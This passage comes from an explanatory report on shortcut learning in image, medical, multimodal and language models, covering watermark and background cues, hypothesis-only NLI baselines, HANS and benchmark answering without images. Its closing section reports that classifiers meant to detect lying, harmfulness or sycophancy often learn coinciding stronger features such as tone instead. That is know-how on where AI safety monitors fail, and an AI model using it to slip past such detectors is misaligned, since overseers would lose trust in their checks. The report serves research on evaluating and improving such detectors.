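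But the drop to 28% is hard to explain if the basic ResNet-50 needed only texture, because each shuffled piece was about 37 pixels wide and kept its texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial edges between pieces may have contributed to the drop.

The two results are compatible, because a network can follow the texture when cues conflict and still need local shape to classify ordinary photographs. Together they support the claim that older ImageNet networks depended more than people do on local detail, but they don't establish that texture alone was responsible. Texture also isn't always a cue in this report's sense. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images depended heavily on texture, which may be what distinguishes a field from a residential area in those images.

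### A watermark on cartons

Researchers planted the cue in Waterbirds, but Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found one that was already in ImageNet. Many training photographs labelled "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, have this watermark.

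Li and colleagues added a transparent Chinese watermark to every validation image, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% on the original images to 49.4%. This was a large failure relative to the network's original score, but not an absolute failure, because guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

The fall alone does not prove that the network used a shortcut, because the watermark also covers part of the object. The carton results are better evidence, because ResNet-50 classified 48% of carton photographs correctly without the watermark and 88% with it. If the watermark had only hidden part of the object, accuracy should have fallen.

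Across all classes, the predicted probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points, so wrong "carton" answers probably explain only part of the 26.7-point loss. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect many other ImageNet classes, which may account for some of the rest.

Larger models and models with more training data lost less accuracy. The average loss across 19 models was 10.7 points, and the most accurate model, at 88.5% on normal images, lost 3.1. But that model's accuracy on cartons rose by 18 points when the watermark was present, so a small fall in overall accuracy can hide a shortcut that affects one class in a thousand. Versions of CLIP that had no extra training on ImageNet gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in a web dataset used to train some of these versions.

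### When a model has several shortcuts

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars to study two cues at once. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each independently match the car 95% of the time.

They then tried to reduce reliance on one cue. One training method was group DRO, which was also used in the Waterbirds study and minimises the loss on the worst group. In this table, group DRO used information about the object but not about the background.

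| Test images | Ordinary training | Group DRO, object known |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Only the background is unusual | 82.2% | 64.3% |
| Only the object is unusual | 86.6% | 95.2% |
| Both are unusual | 28.8% | 40.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so both networks failed in absolute terms when the object and the background were both unusual. Group DRO almost eliminated the loss from an unusual object but more than doubled the loss from an unusual background. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole because suppressing one shortcut seemed to strengthen another.

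*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that the same pattern can arise even when the model does not rely more on the remaining cue. In a simple linear model, the evidence for the correct label is the weight of the intended feature, plus the weights of the cues that agree with the label, minus the weights of those that conflict. The model answers correctly if this total is positive. Each weight is the log-odds that the feature or cue is right, as in the unpenalized classifier described earlier.

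Suppose the car's appearance indicates the correct label 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.197. The background and the object each indicate the correct label 95% of the time, so each has a weight of 2.944. The table shows images where the car's appearance indicates the correct label.

| Test images | Both cues in use | After removing reliance on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Background conflicts, object agrees | 2.197 − 2.944 + 2.944 = 2.197 (right) | 2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747 (wrong) |
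| Both conflict | 2.197 − 2.944 − 2.944 = −3.691 (wrong) | 2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747 (wrong) |

The background has the same weight before and after, but its conflicts do more damage afterwards because the object no longer offsets them. Alavi proves that removing reliance on more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, though it can lower accuracy in particular groups. Alavi's experiments with deep networks, which included cat and dog photographs with four artificial cues, showed the same pattern.

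The UrbanCars results mostly fit this explanation. Li and colleagues tested four methods that used information about one cue, once with the background and once with the object. In all eight cases, accuracy on images where both cues were unusual was higher than after ordinary training. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, was an exception among their other methods. It lowered accuracy on those images from 28.4% to 10.1%, so it probably did increase reliance on the background.

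On ImageNet, the evidence for this trade-off is weaker. Retraining a network's last layer on repainted images to reduce its use of texture raised the accuracy gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase is a difference of three images.

### Chest X-rays

As in the earlier example of hospital watermarks, an X-ray that reveals its hospital also gives information about the diagnosis.

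Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested convolutional networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. They compared how well the networks detected pneumonia at the hospitals that supplied the training images and at other hospitals. Performance varied between hospitals, and networks could identify which hospital an image came from.

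Medical studies often measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and 30% of patients have pneumonia at one but only 2% at the other. A model that recognised the hospital and ignored the lungs would have an AUC of 0.76 on the combined images, so that is the right baseline for the combined test. Its loss would be 0.354 nats, compared with a label-prior loss of 0.440. At a third hospital, its AUC would be 0.5 because all the images would come from the same hospital.

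DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) described a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They found that systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately on X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. They blamed the way developers had collected the training data. If the positive images come from one source and the negative ones from another, anything that identifies the source predicts the diagnosis.

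DeGrave and colleagues add that testing at another hospital is not enough to rule out a shortcut. The other hospital may have the same cue, for example if its staff also use a different machine for the sickest patients.

Later work looked for cues in the data before anyone trained a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that respond only to particular properties of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier separates positive from negative scans with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that cue. COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, contained both the sharpness and contrast cues. Three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither, although they could have contained cues the classifiers did not cover.

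Shortcut learning is not specific to COVID-19 models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists the patient's position and text on the image among the cues that models use, and notes that adding data does not necessarily help.

Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, can reveal that the model relies on a label in the corner of an X-ray. They are less useful for a cue such as contrast, which is spread over the whole image. *RoentMod* instead makes artificial edits to X-rays to find and correct shortcuts.

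Newer general-purpose models can use similar cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut because the wires show that a doctor already suspected illness. Whether wiring counts as a shortcut depends on the task. A pacemaker is good evidence of a heart condition, but a model that relies on wires will not help to find disease that no doctor has noticed. The finding shows that wiring affects the model's answers, but not how much accuracy the model would lose without it.

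### Answering without the image

Multimodal models accept images and text together, and many benchmarks test them with questions about pictures. In a partial-input test, researchers remove the pictures and count how many questions a model still answers correctly. A high score does not show that the model ignores images when it has them.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can answer without the picture. It may use general knowledge, such as how tall refrigerators usually are, or statistical patterns in the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that included them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that included one.

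These scores should be compared with random guessing, which scores higher when there are fewer answer options. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o got 44.8% on CV-Bench without images, where random guessing would get 41.8%. It got 46.6% on VideoMME, where random guessing would get 25%, and 52.3% on the multiple-choice questions of MMMU, a set of university-level problems that mostly have about four options. Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have been able to answer more questions correctly.

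Testing a model that has never seen a benchmark cannot reveal all of the benchmark's statistical patterns. Brown and colleagues therefore divided each test set into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They did this five times, holding out a different part each time. On multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gave to the right answer.

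| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% |

VSI-Bench and MMStar looked about equally hard to answer without images until the model was trained on them. Training didn't make MMMU any easier to answer without images, so GPT-4o's success there probably came mostly from knowledge.

These patterns can also distort the apparent benefits of training. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench. Its score with video rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%. Its score without video rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9% to 44.7%, so most of the improvement did not require the video.

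In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and reported that accuracy without images averaged 70% to 80% of accuracy with images. This ratio does not correct for guessing. If a model scores 80% with images on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, coin flipping would give a ratio of 63%.

The normalised score from the previous section avoids this problem. The last column of the next table shows the model's advantage over guessing when it has no images, divided by its advantage when it has them. The calculation uses the question counts that Asadi and colleagues give for three benchmarks.

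| Benchmark | Guessing | Model | Without images | With images | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 57% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 57% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 52% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 64% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 31% |
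| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 45% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 57% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 35% |

Without images, all three models clearly beat guessing, even on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had removed questions that earlier text-only models could answer. Adding the images raised accuracy by 17 to 40 points. By these counts, the gain from images was slightly larger than the accuracy without them for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, although Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was always larger.

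The wording of the test also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. Without that warning, models often described a picture that did not exist. A test that asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, the model beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could learn the benchmark's patterns from more than 570,000 training questions, so the result is strong evidence that the benchmark is flawed, but not that the multimodal models used the same patterns.

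To clean a benchmark, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions. The models may have answered many of these correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently would eliminate 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option questions, even if the text contained no clues.

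### Recent multimodal models

In *HumanVQA* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 93.5% of questions correctly with images and 55.2% without. Without the images, it kept 12% of its advantage over guessing if each question had two options, or 44% if each had four.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, answered correctly without the image. The paper warns that pooling the models increases the effect of chance. Five independent guessers would produce at least one right answer to a four-option question 76% of the time, although open-ended questions are much harder to guess.

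In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), GPT-5 mini correctly answered 31% of about 263,000 video questions without the video. That would be only 6 points above guessing if every question had four options. Some benchmarks are even harder to answer without the image. Six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, scored between 1% and 9% from the text alone on the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

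A model that needs the image can still use the wrong part of it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, all of which fell to about chance on three benchmarks when given no image. The researchers then replaced an object in each picture with an unrelated one and asked whether the original object was there, so the correct answer was always "no".

Six of the models took this test and wrongly answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest, had the highest rate and did worse than random guessing, while Qwen3-VL-4B had the lowest rate. Lan and colleagues attribute the errors to the surrounding scene, which would make this a modern version of the background shortcut. For example, a model shown a baseball field may report a glove that isn't in the image because gloves are common on baseball fields.

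The strongest recent models still trail people on some visual tasks. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored highest of 25 models on a test of intuitive visual reasoning, with 53.6% against 93.1% for people. This is a failure relative to human performance, but it could come from poor perception or reasoning as easily as from a shortcut.

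## Shortcuts in language models

Early studies of shortcuts in language models compared model accuracy with human performance, random guessing and always predicting the most common label. Two of the best-known cases come from natural language inference, the task behind the SNLI and MNLI datasets, in which a model labels each premise-hypothesis pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

### Labels that half the input gives away

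To build SNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

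The cues came from the workers' writing habits. For an entailed hypothesis, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they tended to add a purpose or a descriptive detail. For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out most other activities. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment.

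Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But guessing at random among the three labels would score only 33% on the hard examples, so the model was also using the premise. Some of the hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cues.

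Removing the easy examples from the dataset would not solve the problem. If someone deleted every contradiction containing "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word would all be neutral or entailed, so the word would become a cue for those labels instead.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets.

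| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MNLI | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
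| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six datasets. On SPR, it also beat the best reported result for the full task, which was 80.6%. It scored 85.3% on ADD-1, no better than always giving the most common label.

The four ties are on the four smallest datasets, where the model gave every example the most common label. It may have had too few examples to learn any cue, so these ties are weak evidence that the datasets contain no cues.

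Later dataset builders tried to make such cues less useful. Hypothesis-only models did much worse on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a collection designed to be difficult for existing models, than on SNLI. But in the second and third of its three rounds, a model trained on the collection and given both sentences scored only 43.3% and 43.0%, while a hypothesis-only model scored 42.6% and 41.5%. The hypothesis alone was little help in these rounds, and adding the premise improved accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

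### Trusting shared words

Some cues involve both the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test set to find out whether models had learned rules based on such overlap. HANS targets three rules, each a special case of the one above it in this table.

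| Rule: the premise implies... | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Training on MNLI penalized these rules very little. Its training set had 2,158 examples that supported the broadest rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right 89% of the time when it applied. Getting all 261 wrong would lower accuracy on the 392,702 training examples by less than 0.07 percentage points. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

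HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates, half of which support the rules and half of which contradict them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". All four models were almost always right when the rules gave the correct answer, but when the rules gave the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

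A score near zero is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near chance. A model that guessed would get about half the examples right, but these models consistently chose the answer that the rules predicted. Their high scores on MNLI also show that they were not answering "entailment" to everything. If McCoy and colleagues had reported only the average over all of HANS, the models would have seemed to be guessing.

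BERT's accuracy varied by sentence type. It correctly judged that the first sentence does not imply the second in 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but in none of the pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The test was also difficult for crowdworkers, who scored 76%, though linguists scored 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the overlap rules probably did not cause their mistakes.

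McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size. Most of the retrained models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types left out of the extra training data. When the added examples included passive sentences only as non-entailments, BERT misclassified every entailed passive sentence, so it may have replaced one shortcut with another.

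### An argument task near human level

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model is given a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that connect the reason to a conclusion. It must choose the warrant that supports the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason might be that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

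BERT's best run scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% average for people without training in the task. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) doubted that BERT had the necessary world knowledge and looked for cues in the warrants.

The strongest single-word cue was "not". In 64% of the examples it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Choosing that warrant and guessing on the other examples would give only about 57% accuracy, so "not" cannot explain BERT's score by itself. But with only the two warrants as input, without the claim or the reason, BERT's best run reached 71.2%.

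Niven and Kao argued that cues explained the remaining six points too. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. This calculation is weak because it adds differences between the best of 20 runs. The median score fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% when the reason was added and to 50.3% when the claim was added instead.

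Their second test is more convincing. They copied each example and negated the claim in the copy, which made the other warrant correct. A rule based only on the warrants selects the same warrant both times, so it gets exactly one of the two versions right. On the combined set, BERT's best run scored 53.3% and its median run 50.5%.

Measured by accuracy, this result comes close to meeting both conditions of the two-part test described earlier. BERT beat guessing on familiar data but did hardly any better than guessing once the warrants alone carried no information. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. Their paper's text states that BERT was trained on the original data for this test, but a table caption describes the training data as adversarial.

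### Cues in the prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. The examples serve as training data, and so few examples usually fit many different rules.

The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between "acquired" shortcuts, which a model picks up from the examples in its prompt, and "instinctive" ones, which it already has before it sees the prompt. For instance, a model may acquire a shortcut from examples that link cities with negative sentiment and countries with positive sentiment, and then label a new sentence negative because it mentions a city. A model may also favour an answer because it appeared often in the examples, even if that answer is wrong for the new question.

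Instinctive shortcuts include a preference for common words or for options in a certain position. In one test from the survey, GPT-4 was asked to decode messages in which each letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded at least half of them for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) but fewer than 3% for any other shift. The procedure is the same for every shift, so the model had not reliably learned the general rule.

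Changing the order of the examples can also move a model's performance from near the best published results to random guessing. This shows that the model is sensitive to irrelevant details, but it doesn't show which rule the model is following.

### Larger models

Among models of BERT's generation, larger versions usually lost less accuracy on shifted data than smaller ones. The newer models in Song and colleagues' survey do not show this advantage. Several studies found larger models no less prone to shortcuts, and others found them more prone. One possible reason is that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, including misleading ones.

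Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight large language models on HANS examples. They asked the models to answer directly, to answer after seeing three worked examples from MNLI, or to reason step by step before answering. This table shows accuracy, averaged over the three overlap rules, on the examples where those rules give the wrong answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Three examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
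|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 37% | 56% | 41% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 16% | 24% | 58% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 43% | 3% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61% | 24% | 57% |
| Gemini-Pro | 65% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 88% | 85% |

Yuan and colleagues report that larger LLaMA2 models relied more on shortcuts unless they reasoned step by step. This pattern is clear only when the prompt included three examples. Accuracy then fell from 56% for the smallest model to 24% for the middle one and 3% for the largest. When the models answered directly, the largest did best. All three LLaMA2 models did better with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers, but GPT-4's average changed little.

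A score near zero could also come from a model that always answers "entailment". The smaller ChatGLM3-6B got every misleading HANS example wrong with three examples in the prompt. But it also scored 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, about what a constant answer would get, so its failure on HANS is not good evidence of an overlap shortcut. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 57.8% on those MNLI pairs, so a constant answer is unlikely to explain its 3% score.

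GPT-4's 85% is far above the scores of the models trained on MNLI in 2019, but HANS had been public for years by then, so GPT-4 may have seen it in training. Yuan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 after adding an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. Its accuracy when answering directly fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Adding repeated statements without a negation, such as "red is red", lowered it to 67.4%, so the strange wording probably accounts for some of the drop to 54.3%.

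These models date from 2023 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. In Xu and Gao's more recent test on agent logs, Claude Sonnet 5, which had not trained on the logs, lost far less accuracy when the cue was moved than the models that had trained on them. The result does not isolate the effect of size, because Claude Sonnet 5 had no chance to learn the cue from those logs.

Overall, stronger models have done much better on some older tests, but the evidence does not show that size alone reduces reliance on shortcuts.

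### Sentence structure and subject area

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a less obvious cue, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. If geography questions usually have a different structure from food questions, a model might use the structure to decide what kind of answer to give. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

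In one study, researchers trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each type of relation had its own sentence structure. The researchers then tested the models on the same kinds of facts, written either in the original structure or in one from another subject area.

| Model size (parameters) | Original wording | Same structure, opposite meaning | Same structure, random words | Structure from another area |
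|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 24% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 40% |

Borrowing a structure from another area cut accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points, with the largest drop in the largest model. When the wording had the opposite meaning, the models still gave the original answer about 90% of the time, so the sentence's claim about the two names had little effect on their answers.

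But accuracy was only 13% to 24% with random words in the same grammatical order, so the models must have relied on the words or on the sentence making some sense, as well as on structure. The result fits a shortcut based on familiar-looking sentences better than one based only on parts of speech.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, and found that changing a request's structure could affect both whether a model refused it and whether it answered correctly. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with reworded instructions from the task's own area and 48% with those from other areas. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

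For these comparisons, Shaib and colleagues did not have access to the exact training data, so they treated an instruction as belonging to the model's own area if the model had answered correctly with it, and to another area if it had not. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that handles some phrasings better than others would also show a drop. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm what those models had trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

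### Training on a reliable cue

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested systems that label text as true or as misinformation. They used a language model to rewrite texts from 16 datasets so that they had a chosen property, such as simple or complex vocabulary. The property matched one label in training and the opposite label in the test.

Five detectors trained on the rewritten texts scored between 77% and 80% under normal conditions. When the researchers reversed a cue based on vocabulary, tone or sentiment, all five scored below 20%. A detector based on BERT scored 7.0% when the vocabulary cue was reversed. A detector that relied entirely on the cue would score close to 0%, so this one was following it almost all the time. The three detectors that used methods intended to reduce such biases did little better.

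Two language models that worked from prompts, without training on the rewritten texts, scored between 52% and 57% on the same tests. Wan and colleagues describe them as robust, but the models could not learn the cue from the training texts, and they had little accuracy to lose because they scored only 54% and 59% to begin with.

The detectors also seemed robust to cues about the supposed age or gender of a text's author, losing only a few points. But human judges could hardly tell which age or gender the rewriting was meant to suggest. The cue was probably too faint to learn, so the small losses do not show that the detectors would be robust to a clearer one.

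In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) varied how often a cue appeared in training. The task was to label short film reviews as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the 2,000 training reviews, Singh put the negative ones in capitals and the positive ones in lower case, and left the rest unchanged.

Trained without the cue, Llama 3.2 1B scored 93.2% on unaltered reviews. When the cue was in 99% of the training reviews, it scored 49.0%, about the same as guessing between two labels. Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Most of Llama's decline came as the share of training reviews with the cue rose from 95% to 99%. At 95%, Llama was 17.8 points more accurate on reviews with the cue than on unaltered ones, and at 99% it was 51 points more accurate.

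The number of unchanged reviews may matter as well as their share. With the cue in 95% of 2,000 reviews, 100 are unchanged, and with the cue in 99%, only 20 are. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training reviews, 99% had the cue and 100 were unchanged. Llama scored 69.6% there, while Gemma hardly benefited, scoring 61.2%.

The type of cue also mattered. When a prefix ("Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:") matched the label in 99% of the training reviews, Gemma still scored 84.2% on reviews without the prefix. Singh could easily detect the prefix in the model's internal activity, so a model can represent a cue without relying on it heavily.

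Singh also proposes a training penalty to reduce reliance on cues. The penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in each of four comparisons, covering two models and two tasks. Identical gains would be a surprising coincidence, and the paper labels its plots of variation between runs "illustrative", so the result needs independent replication.

### Which of two features wins

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose one cue and measured how much it misled a model. An experiment from August 2026 instead compared 37 text features to see which of two a classifier learns when they always occur together.

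Suppose every training passage is either Spanish computer code or English prose. A classifier can separate them perfectly using either language or the presence of code, so the cue-only loss and the intended-feature-only loss are both 0. The held-out passages are Spanish prose and English code, on which the two rules give opposite answers. In this example, the classifier classified these passages by language.

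The features included writing style, such as formality and hedging, and simple marks, such as an emoji or a fixed closing sentence. They also included behaviour relevant to AI safety, such as lying, giving harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Language models wrote most of the passages and checked them for the intended features. Both classes drew on the same topics, so the topic could not reveal the label.

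Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 were usable. The experimenter trained on each pair in both possible combinations, for example Spanish code against English prose and then English code against Spanish prose. This gave 1,326 training runs for each method. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and compared two main methods:

- Fine-tuning adjusted all the model's weights to predict the label.
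- Probing left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations, averaged over the passage.

The classifier's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), measured which feature had more influence on its output. Here p is the probability it assigned to the label that one of the features indicated. Log-odds of 0 mean that the classifier favoured neither label. If it assigned 0.99 to "Spanish" on Spanish prose and 0.90 to "English" on English code, the log-odds in favour of language would be 4.60 and 2.20, and language's margin over code would be their average, 3.40 nats.

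The experimenter then gave each feature a single strength score, choosing the scores so that the difference between any two was as close as possible to the measured margin between those features. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. To test the scores, the experimenter left out one pair at a time, recalculated the scores from the other pairs and predicted the winner of the missing pair.

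The predictions were right for 92.4% of fine-tuned pairs and 96.5% of probed pairs. Predictions based on passage length were right 53% of the time, and those based on the words in the passages about 67%. The results were also consistent across groups of three features. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probing.

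Features that affected a whole passage, such as its language or its use of "leetspeak", which replaces letters with numbers, were among the strongest. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lying could therefore instead learn almost any feature that coincided with lying in the training data.

Making the lies more obvious did not necessarily make a classifier rely on them. In one test, a classifier trained on data where lying coincided with tone was given an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground engines cause the tides. It still classified the passage by tone, with log-odds of 5.6 (a probability of 99.6%). Where the experimenter could make a feature more intense, doing so moved the fine-tuned classifiers an average of 3.7 nats towards the weaker feature,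 and the probes only 0.22. When one feature clearly dominated, its margin was often 5 to 20 nats or more, so the change mostly mattered when the two features were closely matched.

The ranking was similar in other models, and a larger model changed the margins more than the ranking. For probes, the ranking correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from four other models, one of them 19 times as large. For fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.92. In a separate test with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmfulness, but most remained weak.

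A single score per feature does not explain every result. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident, happy passages formed one class and hedged, sad ones the other, but it learned confidence when the experimenter paired confidence with sadness. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs on closely matched features, the model learned neither feature and gave nearly every passage the same label. The two methods' estimates of a feature's strength also often differed, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

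The experimenter also tried to break the perfect link between the features by adding passages where they conflicted and labelling them by the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of these counterexamples rather than their share of the training data. In another test, the training data included all of one conflicting combination, such as Spanish prose, and none of the other. The classifier followed the intended feature on the omitted combination in 69% of cases. It usually failed if the other feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger, and most of these failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

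### Naming the wanted feature

As with the stars and moons, when two features coincide in the training data, the data alone cannot show which one the designers want. The experimenter therefore stated the intended feature in the training prompt. One prompt was an instruction to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. The comparison prompt had the same form but did not specify a feature.

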